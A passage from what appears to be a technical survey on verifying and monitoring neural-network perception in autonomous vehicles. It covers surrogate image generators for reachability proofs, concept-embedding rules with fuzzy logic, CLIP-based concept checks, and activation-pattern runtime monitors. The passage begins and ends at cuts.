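Suppose the car makes one such turn per hour, half of the turns with this error pattern end in a crash, and the target is at most one crash in a million hours. The pattern may then occur in at most one turn in 500,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone takes 1.5 million turns without the pattern. The derivation also assumes that all other components work as designed and that the analysis has found every dangerous pattern.

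### Replacing the camera with a network

Engineers can test the 3.8-metre limit on images with known distances. A proof has to cover every image the camera could take, and this is where the difficulty with pixels returns. One step of the whole system is

$$s_{t+1}=f\bigl(s_t,\;C(P(s_t,w_t))\bigr),$$

where $s_t$ is the state (distance and speed), $P$ is the camera, $w_t$ is everything else that affects the image, $C$ is the perception network with its controller, and $f$ is the physics of the car. The physics takes two lines of algebra and the weights of $C$ are known, but no formula gives the images that are possible at 29 metres. Geometric models of a camera work for structured scenes such as a runway, but not for a street.

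The usual solution is a second network, called a surrogate, that generates an image from the state. Serrano and colleagues used an early form of this for lane markings. The surrogate often takes a few extra inputs, called latent variables, that represent other things that vary, such as the light. The verifier then divides the ranges of the state and latent variables into cells and checks each cell.

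Serrano and colleagues permitted an error of up to 0.25 metres. In 208 hours, the verifier proved that the error stays within this limit in 218 of the 400 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers know where to collect more training images. But the proof covers only the estimate and does not show whether the car stays in its lane.

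Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, included the vehicle's motion in the verification. Their network steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, using images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error, and they divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the range of possible steering commands, and the equations of motion give the resulting range of next states. The program then records every cell that this range touches. A cell is safe if no chain of steps leads from it to the edge of the runway. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from almost any starting position there if the initial heading error is reasonably small.

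### Ten thousand braking problems

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the method to emergency braking, where a car must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. At first they could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is almost 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s.

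The reason was rounding. In one step of 0.05 seconds, this car moves at most 1.5 centimetres, which is enough to touch the next cell. The program then assumes the car could be anywhere in that cell, again moving at up to 0.3 m/s. After 99 such steps, the calculation has the car reaching the obstacle. Computing three steps at once before rounding proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in 3,463, and 3,868 remained open (38.7%, which later work gives as 38%). When Cai and colleagues reduced the controller's rate from 20 commands per second to 5, the car became slightly less safe but only 3.5% of cells remained open, so open cells indicate an imprecise calculation rather than a dangerous car.

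*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) settled all the open cells. The procedure first simulates thousands of random starts per cell to look for crashes. For the remaining cells, it computes the reachable states forwards, splits cells whose bounds are too loose, and then works backwards from the collision to show that no state the car can reach leads to it. The backward step proved 3,774 cells safe, more than all the other steps combined.

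| Camera surrogate | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, a generative adversarial network (GAN), a common type of image generator, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the verification procedure. The colour version had no earlier results at this control rate, and its original GAN produced a problem too large for the graphics processor's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a stochastic world model, a small generator with about 29,000 parameters whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, and settled over 80% of the cells. They had not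 yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

Most of the crashes are physically unavoidable. With the benchmark's braking constants, about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which the car would crash even if it braked fully from the first instant. At most a couple of hundred of the 3,464 greyscale crash cells can therefore be due to the network or controller. A requirement to stop in time needs a condition on the car's starting state, because no car can meet it from every state.

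The more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. The colour result uses a simple network instead of the original, which uses attention, a mechanism that verifiers handle poorly. In a comparison limited to 10 GPU-hours each, the simple network allowed 120 proofs and had an average distance error of 0.38 metres. An attention network of the original size had an error of 0.17 metres but allowed only 10 proofs.

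The size of the state space is the other obstacle. Adding a second vehicle with its own distance and speed would turn 10,000 cells into 100 million, which would take 10 million GPU-hours at the greyscale benchmark's average of 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. Splitting cells only where necessary reduces the computation, but a real street has far more than two vehicles.

### How closely the surrogate resembles the camera

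All these proofs are about the surrogate. If low sun causes a glare that the generator never produces, the car may crash even though the proof is correct. Cai and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this. The usual reply is that the surrogate's faithfulness can be measured.

Katz and colleagues computed how far each training image is from the closest image their generator can produce. This showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But all the training images came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator, so the measurement cannot show how the generator would perform on another runway or in rain.

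Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with images set aside from training, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their colour world model scored 0.82, while the greyscale GAN scored 0.45, the lowest of all the surrogates they compared. The only benchmark with every cell settled therefore uses the least faithful images, so its 6,536 proofs are weak evidence about a real car. The colour proofs are more informative, and the conditions they cover are clear because the latent variable is the sun's height. They do not cover rain or a dirty lens, and here too the "real" images come from a simulator.

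The generated images affect the car only through the controller's reaction, so making them similar to real ones may not be the right goal. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) also penalised their surrogate during training whenever the controller reacted differently to a generated image than to the real one. In a toy task with a car on a hill, this made the images slightly less accurate but reduced the average deviation from the real trajectory from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. For braking, the deviation fell only from 5.28% to 4.45%. A surrogate trained this way suits only the controller used in training. Theirs also produces a single image per state, so it leaves out changes in lighting.

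Measured fidelity is a good reason to prefer one surrogate to another, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the measurements are averages over sampled images and the proof has to hold for every image. A bound on the difference between trajectories would be more useful. Suppose tests showed that the real and surrogate cars stay within one metre of each other in 99.9% of drives. A proof that the surrogate car always stops at least one metre short would then imply that the real car stops in time in 99.9% of drives. Geng and colleagues leave such a bound for future work.

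### A statistical link to the deployed system

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, link proof and deployment without generating images. They divide the state space into tiles, run the real perception system many times in each, and count how often each size of error occurs. If 90 of 100 estimates in a tile are correct, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.82 to 0.95. A probabilistic model checker then uses the worst probabilities within these intervals to compute a lower bound, $1-\beta$, on the chance that the system meets its requirement.

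Peper and colleagues then collect new data where the system will operate and compute the probability, $1-\gamma$, that the error rates there lie within the intervals used in the proof. The method is intended to guarantee, with confidence $1-\gamma$, that the deployed system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. The confidence falls if the new environment differs too much, which is a clear advantage over a proof that stays the same wherever the car is driven.

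They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. In four unchanged environments the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78, and in ten environments with a large added error it was zero. They left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those should count as different. The safety bound was conservative, at 0.58 for an agent that succeeded in every run in the unchanged environments. Wider intervals raise the confidence but lower the safety bound.

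The theorem covers the most conservative method, which uses the confidence of the worst tile, but the reported confidence is the median over all tiles. Up to half of the tiles can therefore fit less well than reported. The model also samples the environment independently at every time step. In the braking example, a crash takes about five bad estimates in a row. If 1% of estimates are bad and the errors are independent, this happens once in 10 billion sequences. But if fog or an unusual vehicle causes the errors, all five estimates can be bad together, and the rate may be close to 1%. A surrogate proof avoids this weakness because it covers every sequence of latent values, including those in which the values stay bad.

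### Requirements that have to stay with perception

A requirement can be moved to system level only if the system's behaviour can be calculated. A segmentation mask of a lung X-ray goes to a doctor, and there is no equation for calculating whether a wrong pixel will lead to harm. The effects of a long text cannot be calculated either, because they depend on who reads it and what they do next.

Even in a car, some requirements concern the information itself, such as telling a person from another obstacle when a collision is unavoidable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add that tests of the whole system need requirements on perception to specify when a violation is meaningful. If a car hits someone who was hidden behind a van until the last moment, the crash is not evidence of a faulty detector, but testers can only conclude this if they have specified what the detector should have been able to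 detect.

A requirement on the reasons for an output also can't be replaced by one on the whole system's behaviour. If the runway detector relies on the simulator's colours instead of the runway's edges, a surrogate trained on the simulator's images reproduces those colours, the aircraft lands correctly from every cell, and the proof succeeds. The detector's reliance on colours may be visible only in its activations.

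## Translating hidden activations into named concepts

A car's object detector might return boxes for people, cars and bicycles, but none for eyes. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis on evidence for driving systems, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), gives the safety requirement that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. Engineers can't test this on the detector's outputs, because none of them represents an eye, and the grounding problem prevents them from testing it directly on pixels. But a network that has learned to find people probably responds to eyes somewhere in its hidden layers. Engineers who can locate that response can search for images where the hidden layers respond to an eye but the output contains no person. In some of those images, the detector has missed a partly hidden pedestrian.

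### A linear model on one layer

Many image networks keep the layout of the image in their hidden layers, so each position $p$ on a coarse grid has its own activation vector $a_p$. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, attaches a small model to one such layer, which computes a score for the concept at every position:

$$c_p=\sigma(w\cdot a_p+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

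The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if each position has two activations, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, a position with activations (1.5, 0.2) scores 0.86 and one with (0.1, 0.5) scores 0.21. The scores, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask for the concept.

Training needs images in which the concept is marked. A program runs these images through the network and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the marks, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The resulting vector $w$, called the concept embedding, is a direction in the space of activations, like the direction for blue sky in the earlier example with two activations.

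The model is deliberately simple because a large one could learn to recognise eyes by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Even simple models can mislead in this way. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a paper on language models, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave words meaningless labels, and probes often learned those labels too.

Schwalbe generated the labels from MS COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators have marked the joints and eyes of many of the people shown. A program draws an arm as a line from shoulder to elbow to wrist, and an eye as a filled circle. This avoids outlining by hand, but the labels are only roughly the right shape. Schwalbe scores the concept masks by intersection over union, summed over the test images. An earlier method, Net2Vec, had averaged less than 0.05 for parts of objects, a score that a model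 can match by marking every pixel. Changes to the training procedure raised the score considerably.

If a concept model recognises arms only on people nearby, a rule about arms is useless for people farther away. Schwalbe therefore tested whether detecting legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes depends on size in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between marked joints, then sorted people into a far group (20% to 38% of the image's height), a middle group (up to 71%) and a close group (up to 133%).

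Concept models trained on all sizes did about equally well on each size group, after allowing for the score's heavier penalty for errors on small objects. Models trained on a single group sometimes did worse, even on that group. The networks therefore seem to represent near and distant limbs partly in the same way, and Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size. The directions for distant people differed most from the common one.

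Schwalbe's test left out anyone who appeared shorter than a fifth of the image's height. The camera in the earlier segmentation example has an image that covers 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a person 1.7 metres tall drops below that limit beyond about 42 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres just to brake, so it may need to plan for people farther away than those in the test.

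### Rules with truth values between 0 and 1

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, combine such concept scores with the detector's own output. In its simplest form, their rule for a pixel $p$ is

$$F(p)=\bigl(\text{Eye}(p)\vee\text{Arm}(p)\vee\dots\bigr)\rightarrow\text{Person}(p).$$

The concept models supply the left side of the rule. For the right side, every pixel inside a detected person's box gets that box's confidence score. A looser form of the rule is also satisfied by a nearby person pixel, because coarse concept masks often extend past a person's outline.

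One could call every score of at least 0.5 true and the rest false, but this discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. Fuzzy logic keeps the scores and replaces "and", "or" and "implies" with arithmetic. "Not $a$" is $1-a$, and "$a$ implies $b$" means "not $a$, or $b$". Schwalbe and colleagues compare three versions:

| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ implies $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,a+b-1)$ | $\min(1,a+b)$ | $\min(1,1-a+b)$ |
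| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ | $\max(1-a,b)$ |
| Product | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a+ab$ |

If all scores are 0 or 1, every row gives the same results as ordinary logic. A hypothetical pixel might instead have scores of 0.45 for eye, 0.45 for arm and 0.1 for person.

| Logic | Body part | Rule holds | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
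| Gödel | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Ordinary logic raises no alarm because neither body part's score reaches 0.5. The fuzzy versions differ in how they combine the two scores. If the scores were probabilities, the correct combined score would be 0.90 if the eye and arm never occupied the same pixel, 0.70 if they were independent, and 0.45 if one never appeared without the other.

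The scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 45% of the pixels that score 0.45 for "eye" should show an eye. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrate a concept model by treating its weights as uncertain and averaging the scores over a range of plausible weights. This improved calibration only slightly. The training objective mattered more, because objectives that give extra weight to rare concepts produced badly calibrated scores.

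The definition of "implies" also affects the number of false alarms. Another common definition for product logic, $\min(1,b/a)$, caused many in the experiments. On a background pixel with scores of 0.02 for body part and 0.004 for person, it gives a truth value of 0.2 and so an alarm score of 0.8, although there is hardly any sign of a body part. The version in the table gives a truth value of 0.98 and so an alarm score of 0.02.

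The pixel results must still be combined into one result per image. An average over all pixels suits a requirement that uses the word "usually", but it hides small failures, as pixel accuracy does for masks. For alarms, Schwalbe and colleagues therefore average the alarm scores within windows of 33 by 33 pixels, each about as tall as a typical head, and use the highest window average in the image.

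### Results for two person detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on Mask R-CNN and on a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, with concept models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. In Mask R-CNN, the intersection over union ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes. If the predicted and labelled areas are equally large, these scores mean that about 31% of the pixels marked as wrist and 61% of those marked as eye are correct. EfficientDet's concept masks were worse for every body part.

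An image counted as faulty if pixels of missed people filled at least half of a 33 by 33 window anywhere in the image. For Mask R-CNN, 27.7% of the images were faulty, and the published scores imply about 58% for EfficientDet. The table uses AUC and F1 score to measure how well the alarm picks out faulty images. The AUC is the probability that a random faulty image has a higher alarm score than a random faultless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faulty images that trigger an alarm).

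| Detector | AUC | Best F1 | F1 if the alarm is always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.62–0.63 | 0.466 | 0.43 |
| EfficientDet D1 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.755 | about 0.74 |

By this measure, the rule is barely better than an alarm that is always on. It is more useful with a high threshold. For EfficientDet, the monitor can catch a tenth of the faulty images with at least 95% of its alarms correct. That is a reasonable result for one rule that needs no second sensor and very little computation. Fuzzy logic helped most when the threshold was untuned. At the default of 0.5, it raised EfficientDet's F1 score from 0.42 to as much as 0.59.

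The team also tried the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part, to find false detections of people. For EfficientDet the AUC reached 0.99, but only 0.03% of its predictions were such errors, and the best F1 score was 0.12. When errors are this rare, most alarms are false even if the predictions are ranked well.

In the images that broke the original rule most clearly, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person split them into separate visible parts. Both findings suggest which training images to add. Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A puppet's eye breaks the rule even when the detector correctly reports no person, and Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that a broken rule is not necessarily an error.

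How far these results carry over to other networks and rules is still unknown. *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a call for a thesis from the University of Lübeck institute where Schwalbe now works, describes the method as demonstrated only on a very small setup. The thesis would compare false alarms with real errors across networks, datasets and rules.

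### Errors of the concept detector and errors of the network

Suppose the rule "an eye implies a person" is found to fail on 4% of test images, and the concept detector is wrong about whether there is an eye on 5% of them. The measured result can differ from the true one only on images where the detector is wrong. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if detector errors caused all the observed failures, to 9%, if all the observed failures are real and detector errors hid another 5%.

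More detail about the errors narrows this range. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 images contain an eye, and the network reports no person in 6,500 of the other 7,000. If the concept detector errs on 5% of images with an eye and 5% of those without, it detects a non-existent eye in 325 of the 6,500, causing a false alarm each time. There are 400 alarms in all, so 75 are real and about four in five are false. Since the detector finds 95% of eyes, the network must have missed about 79 people, or 0.8% of images.

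In general, let $f$ be the concept detector's false-alarm rate on images without eyes, $s$ the share of eyes it finds when the network has missed the person, and $u$ the share of images with neither an eye nor a reported person. If the rule fails on a share $r$ of images, the share $m$ with a missed person is

$$m=\frac{r-f\,u}{s}.$$

With $r=0.04$ and $u=0.65$, the result depends heavily on the other two values.

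| False eyes ($f$) | Eyes found when the person is missed ($s$) | Images with a missed person ($m$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.8% |
| 6% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.5% |

A difference of one percentage point in $f$ determines whether the network looks good or bad. Estimating $f$ to within one point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 labelled images that contain no eyes. People can instead inspect the 400 alarms and count how many are real.

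Inspecting alarms gives no information about $s$, though, and the last row of the table may be the realistic one. The concept detector reads the activations of the network it is supposed to check. If fog or darkness keeps the network from detecting a person, the activations may contain no trace of an eye either, so the rule holds and no alarm is raised. The check can only catch a missed person if a middle layer represents them and a later layer drops that information. A laser scanner does not have this weakness, because its errors do not come from the camera network.

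When a linear concept detector misses an eye, the layer may lack the information, or the detector may have failed to find it. Engineers can try other layers or a more flexible detector. If one of these attempts finds the eye, the network had encoded it and the original detector was at fault. If none does, the network has probably lost the information, although failed attempts can't prove that.

### Concepts described in words

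Every concept so far needed its own labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, replace these with captions. They use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to place the vectors of an image and its caption close together. In the version they use, each vector has 512 numbers.

The network under test also has 512 activations in its last hidden layer, but they mean something different. Mangal and colleagues look for a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ that turn its activations $a(x)$ for an image $x$ into CLIP's vector $g(x)$ for the same image, by minimising the average of

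$$\lVert M\,a(x)+d-g(x)\rVert^2$$

over the training images. For the concept "metallic", they average CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in the network is then the cosine of the angle between this average and the translated activations.

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two kinds of basic statement. One is that a concept is stronger than another in an image, and the other is that the network assigns the image to a certain class. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them into rules such as

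$$\text{predict}(x,\text{truck})\Rightarrow\text{wheels}>\text{ears}.$$

If the network classifies something as a truck, the concept "wheels" should be more strongly present in its activations than the concept "ears". Comparing two concepts avoids the need to set a threshold for when a concept counts as present. The language does not prescribe how to measure strength, so Schwalbe's linear models could replace CLIP.

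The experiment used RIVAL-10, which contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes. The network, a ResNet18, classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these with each of the other twelve attributes gave 72 rules for trucks, and all ten classes together gave 522. On test images of trucks, most of the rules held with high probability, but those involving text were less likely to hold.

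Mangal and colleagues then tried to prove rules for whole regions of activations. A solver looks for an activation vector that the network classifies as a truck even though ears are at least as strong as wheels. If none exists in the region, the rule is proved there. The cosine looks like an obstacle, since solvers handle linear formulas much more easily. But with $z=Ma+d$ for the translated activations, and the concept vectors $q$ scaled to length 1, both cosines contain the same division by the length of $z$, which cancels:

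$$\cos(z,q_{\text{wheels}})>\cos(z,q_{\text{ears}})\iff z\cdot(q_{\text{wheels}}-q_{\text{ears}})>0.$$

The class depends on the activations through a single linear layer, so the whole problem is linear and the solver takes at most a few seconds per rule. The proof does not involve the convolutional layers, which make image networks hard to verify.

The difficulty is now choosing the region to check. The first attempt was a box spanning the lowest to highest value of each activation over all images classified as trucks. Like the earlier high-dimensional boxes, it was almost entirely empty, and the solver found violations in it. A box around only the correctly classified trucks reduced the size of the violations. Eleven smaller boxes, each around trucks that shared a pattern of active neurons, reduced it further. Every rule held in two of these boxes and in one of the ten for cars, but each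 of those three boxes contained only a single point.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and attribute many violations to activation vectors that correspond to no real image. The solver also reports how large a violation can get, so the rules can still be ranked. For trucks, "rectangular over patterned" came closest to holding everywhere, while "wheels over coloured eyes" could fail by a wide margin.

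A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the translation into CLIP's space. On test images, the translation accounts for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. The network classified one photograph of an aeroplane as a ship, while CLIP classified it as an aeroplane, and the translated activations gave "ship". Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match perfectly. Agreement with the network is more useful here for checking it, because a translation that always agreed with CLIP would hide the network's mistakes. But if "wheels" is weak in the translated activations of a truck, either the network may have failed to represent the wheels or the translation may have omitted them. The 4% and 5% problem therefore remains, and the concept detector's error is harder to measure without concept labels.

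In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) work with Schwalbe's type of concept model and raise two objections to using CLIP for the translation. Terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", can be hard for CLIP to separate, and a traffic-sign rule may depend on that difference. The translation also starts from one layer, usually a late one, while simple properties like colour and shape may be clearest in earlier layers and then fade.

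Later work uses the translation for tasks that need no proof. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) summarises how often such comparisons hold for each class and uses the result to find the source of an error. If the network classifies a truck as a cat, the error arose before the last layer if "ears" is stronger than "wheels" in the activations, and in the last layer if "wheels" is stronger. *CAFD* (2026) translates activations into CLIP's space to retrieve the ten most relevant concepts for an image, as part of a method to find inputs on which the network fails.

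### Monitors that look at the scene themselves

CLIP can also process the camera image without using the network's activations. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose this for SemaLens, a planned set of tools for testing and monitoring perception systems. Their example is a NASA rover that must reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. For every image, the monitor compares CLIP's image vector with captions for "on the path" and "at the cone", and treats a caption as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. A small automaton tracks whether the rover has been on the path and still has to reach the cone. In the example, the requirement is met from the third image onwards.

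This monitor checks the scene, and its result does not depend on what the rover's network computed. If the rover's own detector fails to recognise the cone but CLIP recognises it, the monitor reports no problem. This independence can be an advantage, as with a laser scanner, but only if someone compares CLIP's result with the network's. SemaLens also includes a separate module that translates a network's activations into CLIP's space, and only that module examines the network itself.

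The threshold of 0.4 also needs justification, because a similarity of 0.4 is not a 40% probability. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate cones, and subtracts each group's average before comparing them. This separation matters less when comparing two captions for the same image, as in Con_spec, because it affects both similarities.

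Hoxha and colleagues, whose May 2026 method estimates the margins of basic conditions from images, replace such a threshold with a calibrated one. Their monitor compresses the latest four images into a latent vector of 128 numbers and uses it to estimate margins for requirements about the past, such as "the space in front was sufficient throughout the last 16 steps". To calibrate these estimates by conformal inference, the team picks one random moment from each of 1,000 recorded episodes and measures how far the estimate exceeded the true margin. For a 90% guarantee, they subtract the 901st smallest of these errors from each new estimate. If that error is 0.56, an estimated margin of 1.0 certifies the requirement with 0.44 to spare, and an estimate of 0.4 leaves it uncertain.

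The monitor can estimate the margin at every step and take the smallest, or it can estimate the smallest margin over the whole period directly. In a simulated crossroads with pedestrians, the step-by-step method needed a deduction of 2.25 over 16 steps, because one bad estimate is enough to spoil the result. It certified 60% of moments, although all of them were safe. The direct method needed a deduction of 0.56 and certified 87%. Over a single step, the step-by-step method needed a smaller deduction than the direct method (0.21 versus 0.33), because the current margin is easier to learn than the smallest margin over a period. With a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of an episode at once, the direct method certified only 37% of moments over 16 steps.

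The 90% guarantee applies to all moments together, most of which are safe. In recorded traffic from Waymo, one safety-critical condition failed at about 4% of moments, and the direct method wrongly certified 32% of these as safe. These errors were only 1.3% of all moments, so the guarantee still held.

The latent vector comes from the monitor's own network, which Hoxha and colleagues trained for this purpose. As with SemaLens, the result describes the scene, not the network that drives the car. However, the calibration does not depend on using this particular network, and they point out that another pretrained vision network could supply the vector, with only the final part retrained. An engineer could therefore try the driving network's activations, and the monitor would then show what can be inferred about the scene from them.

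### Readable and used

A concept can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. An alarm based on such a concept can still be useful. For example, "eye without person" can serve as an alarm if it often coincides with a missed pedestrian, even if the eye concept doesn't affect the output. But reading concepts from activations is not enough to check a requirement on the reasons for an output, such as that a truck must be recognised by its wheels.

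Interventions test this by changing the activations and observing the effect. *Amnesic Probing* removes a concept and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case, with a single direction $w$ for the concept, the altered activation vector is

$$\tilde a=a-\frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

In the earlier example, blue sky adds (3, 4) to the activations and haze adds (4, −3), so an image with both gives $a=(7, 1)$. For the sky direction $w=(3, 4)$, $w\cdot a$ and $w\cdot w$ are both 25, so the sky component of $a$ is $\frac{25}{25}w=(3, 4)$. Subtracting it leaves only the haze, (4, −3). The remaining layers then compute the output from the altered vector. If the output changes much more than it does when a random direction of similar size is removed, the network probably uses the concept.

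Removing a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the concept again in what remains. The original procedure trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats this dozens of times. *LEACE* (2023) points out that this can remove hundreds of dimensions, so it is unclear whether the loss of the concept or the general damage changed the output. Its own method makes one limited change, calculated so that no linear model can detect the concept afterwards. When the researchers used this method to remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT, the effect was concentrated in layer 11. How well a probe detects a property does not generally predict how much removing that property affects the output.

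An unchanged output is weaker evidence. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed information about the answer that a language model was supposed to give, but the model's performance did not drop. The model must have been using that information, so some of it probably survived in a form that the probes did not find. The researchers suggest doing the opposite and keeping only the directions that the probes identified. If the model still works, those directions contain the information it needs.

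Another intervention copies a concept from one input to another instead of deleting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes how researchers run the model on one input, extract the part of its activations that lies along the probe's directions, and insert that part into a run on a different input. For the person detector, researchers could take the eye component from a photograph of a face and insert it where the eye would be in a photograph of someone whose face is covered. If the confidence for "person" rises, the detector uses eyes. This method also keeps the altered activations closer to those that real images produce than deletion does.

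Such tests can give quite different results from probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into many features, then ranked them by their weight in a probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Many features with a high weight in the probe had little influence on the answers, although a smaller group ranked high on both lists.

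Rule checks can mislead in the same way. Dankworth and colleagues point out that "red and octagonal implies stop sign" holds for every image in which the concept models find no octagon, so a network that has never learned octagons can satisfy the rule perfectly. To create such a case, they pasted a small coloured rectangle, different for each class, into traffic-sign images so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. High compliance with the rules then coincided with reliance on the rectangle.

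Their remedy is to search for small changes to an image that break a rule, then retrain the network on the changed images. For "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", the search can find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although its activations no longer show an octagon. Retraining on such images raised one network's F1 score on the traffic signs with rectangles from 0.13 to 0.94. Retraining on ordinary attacks, which only try to change the predicted class, raised it to 0.93, so most of the gain did not depend on concepts. The search can also produce images in which the concept model misses an octagon that the network still detects, so people have to inspect the changed images before concluding that the network is at fault.

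## Ranges and patterns of hidden neurons

Comparing a network's activations with those recorded on its training images takes less work than checking them for a concept such as an eye or an octagon, which requires someone to name the concept, label examples and measure how often the concept detector is wrong. After training, a program runs the training images through the network once more and records the activations. In operation, it raises an alarm if new activations do not resemble the recorded ones.

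The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a record. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. It labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with a score above 0.95.

But the record is a product of training, not a requirement that someone specified, so each method that uses it needs a justification for treating departures from it as faults.

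### A monitor for four neurons

Take a hidden layer with four ReLU neurons, and four training images that the network correctly classifies as trucks.

| Image | Activations | On/off pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0, 1.5, 0 | 1010 |
| B | 1.6, 0, 1.1, 0 | 1010 |
| C | 0, 1.8, 0, 2.2 | 0101 |
| D | 0, 1.4, 0, 1.9 | 0101 |

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores only the patterns. For each class, it keeps the pattern of every training image that the network classified correctly. In this example, those patterns are 1010 and 0101. If the network later classifies an image as a truck and the image's pattern is not stored for trucks, the monitor raises an alarm.

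An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose states differ. A distance of 1 adds 1110, 1000 and six others, which makes 10 of the 16 possible patterns acceptable. A distance of 2 makes all 16 acceptable, so the monitor never raises an alarm. In a larger layer of 40 neurons, a distance of 2 adds only 820 of about a trillion possible patterns for each stored one.

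Box abstraction stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron instead. A single box around all four trucks would have empty corners, as in the ball-in-box calculation. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to group similar training images within each class and draw one box per group. Here A and B form one group, and C and D the other. The monitors react differently to new images.

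| New activations | Same pattern | Distance up to 1 | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0, 1.3, 0 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 9.0, 0, 0.1, 0 | accept | accept | alarm | alarm |
| 1.8, 0.1, 1.3, 0 | alarm | accept | accept | alarm |
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 2.2 | alarm | alarm | accept | alarm |

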